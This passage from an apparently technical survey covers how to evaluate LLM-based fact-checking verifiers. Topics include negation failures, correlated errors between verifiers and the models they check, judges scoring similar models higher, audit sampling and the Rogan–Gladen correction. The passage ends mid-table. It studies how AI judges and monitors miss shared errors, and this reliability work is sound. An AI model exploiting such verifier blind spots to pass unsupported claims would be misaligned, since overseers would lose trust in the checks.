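Seo, Moon and Lim tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and editing the model's stored facts, but none consistently improved results on the models tested. With four examples and written reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 51.1% on the negated HaluEval texts and Qwen3 4B scored 53.5%, barely better than always giving the same answer. Larger reasoning models may respond differently to these methods.

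Training has had larger effects, mostly on other tasks. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to move further from its original answer the more confident it had been in that answer. On five benchmarks outside the training data, the trained model changed its answer under negation in 85.0% of cases, up from 46.9%, while its average on general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.5%, but largely by repeating the same few answers. A verifier could similarly learn to give one verdict for all negated claims, so its training data should include many negated claims that the evidence supports.

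When training smaller classifiers, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to claims that contained a telltale phrase but did not have the label that usually goes with it. BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by 1.6 points. Rezaei and Blanco further trained BERT-large to distinguish real next sentences from versions with reversed polarity. On CondaQA, the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1%, which is still far too low to rely on.

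*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) presents another method, which needs no training. A model judges a claim and its negation, and the method then reconciles the two answers. If the claim is supported, its negation must be refuted, and if the evidence leaves either one undecided, both must be undecided. The method improved both models tested on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, mainly by turning abstentions into definite answers.

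In a verifier, that gain carries a risk of marking unsupported claims as supported, because some abstentions are correct. The paper advises care where the text leaves the answer open. A team can still use the check without the reconciliation by running the claim and its negation separately and having a person review any incompatible verdicts.

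## Errors the verifier shares with the model it checks

A verifier that handles numbers and negation well can still miss the falsehoods that another model tends to produce. For example, a model might write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a myth it picked up from web pages in its training data. A verifier trained on many of the same pages may judge the claim plausible. If it accepts the claim, the two models have made a shared error.

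Evidence should prevent this. If the packet contains an astronaut's statement that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon, the verdict should be "refuted", regardless of the verifier's prior knowledge. But a verifier that lets that knowledge override the packet, or fill gaps in it, can still accept the myth. The tests behind REAL and PAVE can reveal these behaviors, but not whether the verifier and the other model make mistakes on the same claims.

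### How often two models fail together

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of claims on which two models err. If their errors are independent, both err on p₁ × p₂ of the claims. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on combining the decisions of several AI validators, measures dependence by the correlation ρ, which is the covariance of the two models' errors divided by the square root of the product of their variances. An error with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so

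P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model errs on 10% of claims, both err on 1% when ρ is 0 and on 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

The difference matters a lot for a verifier. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and a verifier that checks all 1,000 returns 100 wrong verdicts.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 10 | 55 |
| True claims rejected | 90 | 45 |
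| Verifier's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The verifier's accuracy is the same in both columns, but in the second it misses more than half of the false claims.

The correlation ρ between the writer's errors and the verifier's can't reach 1 when their error rates differ. If the writer errs on 10% of claims and the verifier on 2%, ρ is at most 0.43, even if all of the verifier's errors are on claims the writer got wrong. A team should therefore report the number of joint failures along with the correlation.

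Repeating a check with the same verifier does little to catch the errors it shares with the generator. Suppose the verifier always accepts one in 20 of the generator's false claims and has a 5% chance of accepting any of the others on each check. A single check lets through about 9.8% of the false claims, and requiring three acceptances in a row still lets through about 5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models such blind spots and argues that tests must use the generator's own errors, because a verifier that catches random errors may still miss the generator's. Citing earlier work, the paper adds that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A team that upgrades its generator should therefore test the verifier again.

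### What the 2025 studies measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 12.7% for random choices, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% for random choices.

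Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more than two average models. Using a verifier from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the shared errors, especially if both models are good. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the accuracy effect, though, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

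Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how similarity affects judging. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. κ is 0 if errors coincide as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always fall on the same items. When the two models have equal error rates, κ equals ρ. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

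In one study, nine LLM judges assessed written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles good models and should score them well. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

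In one of their examples, the judge, Qwen2.5 72B (2024), accepted 71% of the written answers by Qwen2.5 7B, which got only 41% of the questions right in multiple-choice form. If its written answers were about as accurate, the judge accepted at least half of the wrong ones.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

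Neither study gave the judges any evidence. Goel and colleagues' judges relied on their own knowledge. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Both experiments therefore resemble verification with no retrieved evidence. We can infer from the results that shared errors persist when the verifier does have evidence, but neither study tested this. The inference is most plausible for a verifier that relies heavily on prior knowledge.

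### Newer judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured error correlations between judges that choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table gives results on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a test for such judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | ρ | Independent equivalent | Majority-vote accuracy |
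|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (2026) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| These six plus five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This fits the joint-failure formula, which gives 4.8% joint failures for error rates of 8% and a ρ of 0.56, against 0.6% for independent errors. Using models from three companies did not prevent these shared errors. Across the six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

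Leading and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models alone, because the open models made so many errors of their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

These judges had no evidence packets either, and preference labels can be debatable. On the safety dataset, the three leading models agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. So some of their shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

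Different kinds of systems can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster at scoring text against a rubric, and found that the two kinds' errors were correlated. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten scoring conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. A clearer written standard might therefore remove some errors that look like a weakness shared by both kinds of model.

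In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (all 2026) overlapped by an average of only 16.1% when checking research reports and 20.6% when checking coding work. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. How much independence this overlap indicates depends on the models' error rates. If overlap means the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two models with independent errors would overlap by about 5% if each erred on 10% of items, and by 18% if each erred on 30%.

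### How much the source helps

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had the same judges check a text with and without the source it was supposed to follow. One judge checked an answer claiming that the retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It found no error in three runs without the passages. When given the passages, it pointed to a price in them of $100 to $300 per square foot.

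On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance. They scored 0.775 to 0.795 with the source. Although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it, so a more capable model is a poor substitute for missing evidence. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the judges shared with the models that wrote the texts.

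### One model for both search and verdict

A shared error can also enter through the search. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied HerO, a system in which a language model writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim and the software then searches for similar real documents. The model turns the results into questions and answers and gives a verdict. In the paper's version, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) did all the writing and judging, so its biases could affect both what the search found and how the model interpreted the results.

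Bakke and Heggelund ran 500 AVeriTeC claims through the system three times, telling the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. They say that about half of the retrieved documents were unique to one slant, but their overlap scores, from 0.42 to 0.56, divide the shared documents by all the documents in either set. If the sets were the same size, between 28% and 41% of each was missing from the other, which is still a large difference.

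The verdicts changed much less. Supportive articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four points over the ordinary system and lowered "refuted" by four. The other two slants didn't change any share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is robust to changes in the evidence, but verdicts on individual claims can change in opposite directions and leave the totals the same. The verdicts could also be stable because of documents the searches had in common, or because of the model's memory.

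They also asked the model to judge the claims without any evidence. It reached a verdict on 265 and answered "not enough evidence" on 235. The full system also refuted 81% of the claims that the model had refuted from memory, but it refuted two thirds of all claims, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. The published figures also imply that it supported only about 38 of the 99 claims that the model had supported from memory. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the system's verdicts. Comparing the verdicts claim by claim across the three slants, then removing the documents that the searches shared, would show more about memory's influence.

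The model also refused to write some of the supportive articles, such as one for the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with two claims when asked for refuting articles. It still wrote most of the eight articles requested for those 94 claims, so the search had some supportive articles to work from. Pooling the results of searches with supportive and refuting articles would reduce the imbalance, as would adding a search with the claim's own words.

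### More roles or a larger model

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several judges the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with a packet that mixed the annotators' questions and answers with items written for other claims. No model could search for more evidence.

They compared single judges with two methods that use more computation. The first takes a majority vote over five readings by the same model, each with the passages in a different order. In the second, which they call a Tribunal, two roles quote evidence about the claim and software checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to show, and software either derives a verdict from the auditor's readings or abstains.

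| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Verdicts other than "not enough information" | Share of those correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, Qwen3.5 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

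The Tribunal did worse than the single 9B judge because it abstained on 132 claims. Using the judge's verdict for those claims and the Tribunal's for the rest got 195 right, about the same as the vote and at a similar cost.

The larger models did worse than the 9B model mainly because they abstained more. One claim names two men who threw bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence packet describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B model answered "supported", while the 27B and Gemma models abstained. Under a strict standard of support, the larger models were right to abstain. The team had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched reasoning off, so the result doesn't show that small verifiers are better in general.

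This study measures errors shared by judges that are given evidence. The table gives error consistency and, for claims that both judges got wrong, how often they gave the same wrong verdict.

| Pair | κ | Both wrong | Same wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B and its vote of five | 0.83 | 94 | 81 |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | 124 | 115 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 88 | 65 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | 88 | 62 |
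| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 | 94 | 57 |

Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, when about 67 would be expected if their errors were independent. These two models came from different companies but shared more errors than the two Qwen models did. The vote of five also repeated most of the single judge's errors, so its small gain probably came from evening out the effects of passage order.

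About 113 of Qwen 27B's 141 wrong verdicts were abstentions on claims with a different label, so these shared errors mostly don't come from falsehoods that both models learned. Two verifiers that apply the same strict reading will make the same "errors" when scored against a permissive benchmark, whatever they learned in training. Because the claims came from people, the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier is more likely to accept the false claims of a related model.

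Using an auditor from a different model family did not help. Among claims that the Qwen 27B judge got wrong and the Tribunal decided, the Tribunal was also wrong on 24 of 52 with a Qwen 27B auditor and 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor, a difference within the margin of error. The Tribunal's verdicts were most independent when it combined a 9B auditor with 27B models in the other roles. Replacing the 27B judge's verdicts with these raised its score from 156 to 186, but the 9B judge had scored 186 on its own.

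A different auditor could still catch individual mistakes. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotated evidence and left only the items written for other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one item mentioned a prank website called React 365. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal quoted this as proof that the claim was a prank, the auditor accepted the quotation, and the verdict was "refuted". A 27B auditor rejected it. Over all 300 claims, the larger auditor reduced the number of decided verdicts from 38 to 25. Some decided verdicts may have been justified, because a few of the leftover items were relevant to the claim.

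In an earlier test with retrieved web pages, the team used the 9B model both as the judge and in every role of the Tribunal. The judge was wrong on 25 of the claims the Tribunal decided, and the Tribunal was also wrong on 22 of those 25. Adding roles provided very little independent checking.

### Combining a language model with an NLI model

An NLI model is smaller than a large language model and trained differently, so it seems like a natural second opinion. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested this on 2,035 scientific claims. An NLI model and three language models each judged the same five retrieved sentences. If the two kinds of verifier disagreed, the system returned "not enough evidence".

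| Language model | Agreed with NLI | Correct when they agreed | Accuracy alone → combined | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 30.8% | 91.2% | 80.8% → 74.8% | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 33.0% | 88.5% | 81.1% → 75.4% | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% → 72.2% | 77 | 178 |

Most of the disagreement arose because the NLI model hardly ever abstained. It labelled 978 of the 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims as supported or contradicted. Much of this error came from how the system combined the model's outputs. The model scored one sentence at a time, and the software compared only the probabilities of support and contradiction, ignoring the probability that the sentence was neutral. For 61.5% of those 978 claims, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral, so the small remainder decided the verdict. The experiment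 is therefore weak evidence of how a better-designed NLI check would perform.

The rule for disagreements caused further losses. The NLI model was right on 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, but the combined system could only abstain on them. If the system had picked the right verifier for each claim, its macro F1 would have reached 0.834, compared with 0.794 for Qwen3 alone and 0.739 for the combination.

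Accuracy also doesn't show a benefit for teams that mainly want to avoid false "supported" verdicts. Mistral wrongly marked 236 claims as supported. The published precision and recall imply that the combination cut this to about 117 but lost about 170 correct "supported" verdicts, or roughly 1.4 for each false one it removed. For Qwen3, which had only 37 false "supported" verdicts, the combination removed about ten and lost about 120 correct ones. The combination could be worth using with Mistral where false support does serious harm, but hardly ever with Qwen3.

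When Qwen3 and the NLI model agreed, their accuracy was 91.2%, though the claims they agreed on may have been easier. The two disagreed on 69% of claims, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements would still have to check most of the claims.

### When a second verifier helps

Suppose two equally good verifiers must both accept a claim before the system marks it "supported". Each wrongly accepts a share a of inadequate packets and wrongly rejects a share r of adequate ones. The correlation between their errors is ρₐ on inadequate packets and ρᵣ on adequate ones. Compared with using one verifier,

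- false support falls by a(1 − a)(1 − ρₐ)
- false rejection rises by r(1 − r)(1 − ρᵣ)

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of unsupported claims and reject 10% of supported ones, and a claim passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, adding the second verifier lowers the false support rate by 16 percentage points and raises the false rejection rate by 9. If their false acceptances have a correlation of 0.56 and their false rejections remain independent, false support falls by only 7 points, while false rejection still rises by 9. A second verifier that accepts the same unsupported claims as the first but rejects different supported ones therefore mainly adds errors. A team can't detect this from one overall correlation, so it should measure the correlations for false acceptance and false rejection separately.

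A second verifier that cannot see the evidence can do harm even when it cannot change the verdict. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of constraints the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any feedback raised the share to 87% instead.

To find out whether a verifier shares errors with the model it checks, a team can collect false claims from two writing models, A and B, and have people confirm that each packet fails to establish its claim. Models A and B then both act as verifier on all the claims. Suppose they produce these rates of false support:

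| | A's false claims | B's false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 30% | 20% |
| Verifier B | 22% | 25% |

The average is 27.5% when a model checks its own claims and 21% when it checks the other model's, a difference of 6.5 points. Because both models verify both sets of claims, this difference cannot be explained solely by one verifier being generally more lenient or one set of claims being harder. Repeating the test with empty packets would show how much the evidence reduces the effect.

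No published experiment appears to have run this comparison with fixed evidence packets, either on models from the second half of 2026 or on earlier ones. Until one does, a team has better reason to choose a second verifier based on its measured errors on the writer's false claims than based on which company made it.

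## Measuring the verifier's error rates and correcting the score

To measure a verifier's errors, a team has to audit it by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of claims. The audit also shows whether the verifier's score for the writing model is too high or too low, and by how much.

### Running the audit

An audit has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of claims from the writing model's real outputs. Save the evidence packet and the verifier's verdict for each claim.
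2. Have at least two people label each claim as supported or unsupported by its saved packet. They follow the written definition of support and do not see the verdict.
3. Write a separate set of paired edits for each type of error, such as opposite evidence, a missing premise, a changed quantity or an added negation.
4. Report false rejection and false support as separate rates.

The paired edits show which errors the verifier makes, but they don't belong in the overall error rates because the team chose how many of each kind to write. A small set also gives weak evidence. If a verifier catches all of 60 edited numbers, it could still miss up to about 5% of such edits in the long run (the "rule of three" divides 3 by the number of trials).

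The random sample should cover many answers, since claims from one answer often share a packet and a mistake. Marking the claims that matter most also helps. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models they tested as verifiers did worse on those claims than on supplementary ones, a gap that the overall scores hid.

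Human labels are expensive and still contain errors. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on three annotators, who looked for evidence in up to ten web pages. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the original label on 94% of them, but they saw the passage behind that label, which makes agreement more likely. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) reports a much worse result for claims from long research reports, where specialists with PhD-level training, working unaided, labelled only 60.8% of a hidden test set correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which experts ruled on verifiers' objections to the existing labels.

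Label errors distort the false support rate most, because unsupported claims are usually rare. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of 900 supported claims and 25% of 100 unsupported ones. If annotators mislabel 5% of the supported claims as unsupported, 45 claims are added to the 100 that are actually unsupported, and the verifier accepts about 43 of those 45. The measured false support rate is then 68 out of 145, or 47%, instead of 25%.

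Since the ClearFacts review found many wrong labels in published benchmarks, every claim labelled "unsupported" is worth rechecking. Rechecking only the labels that differ from the verifier's judgments would make the verifier look more accurate than it is.

### Why invented falsehoods can understate false support

A team could avoid much of this labelling by inventing false claims, because it would already know they were false. But invented claims often contradict the packet outright, while a writing model's unsupported claim may follow the source closely and add one detail. Claims that the writing model didn't produce also miss the errors it shares with the verifier.

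In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers, including GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B (both 2024), on claims mostly taken from real model outputs. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. A test set of crudely invented claims that share little wording with the source would therefore underestimate how often a verifier accepts unsupported claims.

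Some invented falsehoods are hard to detect. Changing one digit in a copied sentence leaves nearly all the wording in place, so a test made up of such edits could overstate how often the verifier accepts unsupported claims in real outputs. The correction requires the rate measured on those outputs.

### Correcting the score

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of supported claims that the verifier judges supported. Specificity (Sp) is the share of unsupported claims that it judges unsupported, whether it answers "refuted" or "not enough information". The false rejection rate is therefore 1 − Se, and the false support rate is 1 − Sp.

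Let π be the true share of supported claims and q the share that the verifier judges supported. The verifier accepts some claims correctly and others wrongly, so

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives

q = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores that language models give to other models.

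Suppose a verifier with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.75 judges 88% of a model's claims supported. The corrected rate is

(0.88 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90

The same result in counts, for 1,000 claims:

| | Judged supported | Judged unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The raw score is two points too low, even though the verifier accepts a quarter of the unsupported claims. Unsupported claims are so rare here that the 45 false rejections outnumber the 25 cases of false support. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 83.3% of claims are supported. Below that point the raw score is too high, so a model with 60% of its claims supported would score 67%.

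The correction changes only the overall rate. It can't identify the 25 unsupported claims among the 880 that the verifier accepted.

### How a verifier can reverse a ranking

If a verifier errs at the same rates on every model, the raw scores are wrong but the better model still scores higher. The order can change when the verifier shares more errors with one model than with another. A higher correlation between the verifier's errors and a model's errors in the joint-failure formula corresponds to a lower Sp for that model here. The table compares two models, with Se = 0.95 for both.

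| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of supported claims | 85% | 80% |
| Sp on this model's claims | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Supported claims accepted | 80.75% | 76% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 1.5% | 8% |
| Raw score | 82.25% | 84% |
| Corrected with the model's own Sp | 85% | 80% |
| Corrected with an average Sp of 0.75 | 81.8% | 84.3% |

Model A is five points better but scores 1.75 points lower. Correcting each score with the model's own Sp restores the right order. Using one average Sp for both widens the false gap from 1.75 points to 2.5, because the correction divides it by 0.70.

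Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting with shared error rates made a comparison between two models worse. Mistral Large judged their answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large was grading exam answers, not checking claims against evidence packets, so the size of these errors may not carry over to a verifier.

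Reversals may also be uncommon. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of writing models on eight datasets. On average, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly reported or missed a significant difference in 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B did so in 20%. However, none of their verifiers preferred the worse model when people's labels showed a significant difference. Each dataset contained at most six writing models, and most pairs were too close to separate.

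### How many claims to label

To estimate a share p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

claims. For Sp = 0.75 and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025, or about 289 unsupported claims. If only 10% of the model's claims are unsupported, the team has to label about 2,890 random claims to find them. At $7.50 each, this would cost nearly $21,700.

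Unsupported claims are much faster to find among those the verifier rejected. In the example above, 75 of the 120 rejected claims are unsupported, compared with 25 of the 880 accepted ones. A team can sample rejected claims more heavily if it also samples accepted ones and weights each claim by the number it represents, but the simple formula for n then no longer applies. If the team labelled only rejected claims, Sp would appear to be 100%, because every unsupported claim in the sample would be one the verifier had caught.

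The margin for Sp is not the main source of uncertainty in the corrected rate when most claims are supported. The table shows the effect of changing one error rate at a time, starting from a corrected rate of 90%. With 289 claims of each kind, the margins are about 5 points for Sp and 2.5 points for Se.

| Error rates | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Sp = 0.70, Se = 0.95 | 89.2% |
| Sp = 0.80, Se = 0.95 | 90.7% |
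| Sp = 0.75, Se = 0.925 | 93.3% |
| Sp = 0.75, Se = 0.975 | 86.9% |

A small error in Se matters more because it applies to nine tenths of the claims. If the team mainly wants a precise corrected rate, the rule Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive for dividing the labels suggests labeling roughly three supported claims for every unsupported one here. The team needs labels on unsupported claims if its main goal is to measure how often the verifier accepts them.

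### The interval around a corrected rate

The uncertainty in q, Sp and Se combines as follows, where n is the number of claims that the verifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the audit:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With n = 1,000 and 289 audited claims of each kind, the corrected rate is 90% ± 4.4 points, and the raw score is 88% ± 2.0 points. The raw interval is narrower only because it leaves out the verifier's errors, and its upper end barely reaches the true value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also make small adjustments to the counts so that the interval works better with few labels.

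Resampling can produce the interval without the formula, and can allow for claims that come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for GPT-5.4 (2026), which judged whether two items from different reviews of a paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, Se was 61/70 and Sp was 91/94. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values of Se and Sp, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A team auditing a verifier can resample whole answers in the same way, and repeat some runs to account for identical requests giving different results.

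The audit labels can also estimate the supported share directly, and sometimes they do it better than the correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels:

π = h + λ × (q − qₐ)

Here h is the share of audited claims that people labelled supported, qₐ is the share of the same claims that the verifier accepted, and q is the verifier's score on the much larger unlabelled set. Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone. Setting it to 1 adds h − qₐ, the average difference between the human and verifier labels, to q. A version called PPI++ uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

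For the example verifier, with 578 labels on a random sample and a practically unlimited number of verdicts, the formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 2.4 points |
| Correction with Se and Sp | ± 2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 2.2 points |
| PPI++, λ ≈ 0.6 | ± 1.9 points |

The correction does worse here than ignoring the verifier. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between answers, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) came closer to being worth using. On AlpacaEval, another test of preferences, GPT-4.1 mini (2025) was good enough to be worth using.

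The correction's advantage is that a team can measure Se and Sp in one audit and reuse them on new data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of supported claims differs between the audit and the new data, while prediction-powered inference does not. But they assume that Se and Sp stay the same, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology case. When comparing models, it is safer to label a random sample from each one and use PPI++. The correction suits a series of batches from one model, with a new audit after each update to the model or the verifier.

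### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. If J is 0.10, a one-point error in q moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. A verifier that accepts unsupported claims as often as supported ones has a J of zero, so its score carries no information about the true rate.

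A verifier that accepts every claim is one such case, since Se is 1, Sp is 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food and drink ordering assistant whose automatic check passed all of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the software that set the final result responded only to missing replies and a few fixed rules. The remedy is to repair the software, since no statistical correction can recover the information it ignores.

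A corrected rate above 100% or below zero is another warning. It occurs when q is higher than Se or lower than 1 − Sp, either by chance in a small sample or because the audit's error rates don't apply to the new claims.

A verifier's error rates measured on one model's claims often don't correct its scores accurately for another model's claims. Godbole and Jia measured Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B's error rates on one model's claims from RAGTruth, a set of answers based on source documents, then used those rates to correct its scores for the other five models. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

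| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Corrected | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (news) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent News | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| MARCO (web questions) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp (business data) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made three of the four estimates worse. It did the most harm when the error rates were measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo's output, which had the fewest unsupported claims and therefore too few examples to estimate Sp well. In that case, the average error on CNN/DM reached 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the best model.

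The last column shows a simpler method, which works when the verifier returns a probability. The team moves the threshold for "supported" until the share of claims the verifier accepts matches the share that humans labelled as supported in the audit. This improved the estimates on every subset. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of Se and Sp, made them worse.

A favourable J does not guarantee an accurate correction either. In Fiedler's test on maths questions, the difference in J between the two writing models was not statistically significant, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Yet with Mistral Large as the verifier, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting Se, Sp and J with intervals, along with the difference in J when comparing models.

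### Where current verifiers stand

LLM-AggreFact is the main public ranking for this task. It has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 datasets and ranks systems by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) give the standings as of 15 November 2026, along with the score they measured for their own company's system. The table shows the average and the scores on four of the datasets.

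| System | Average | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
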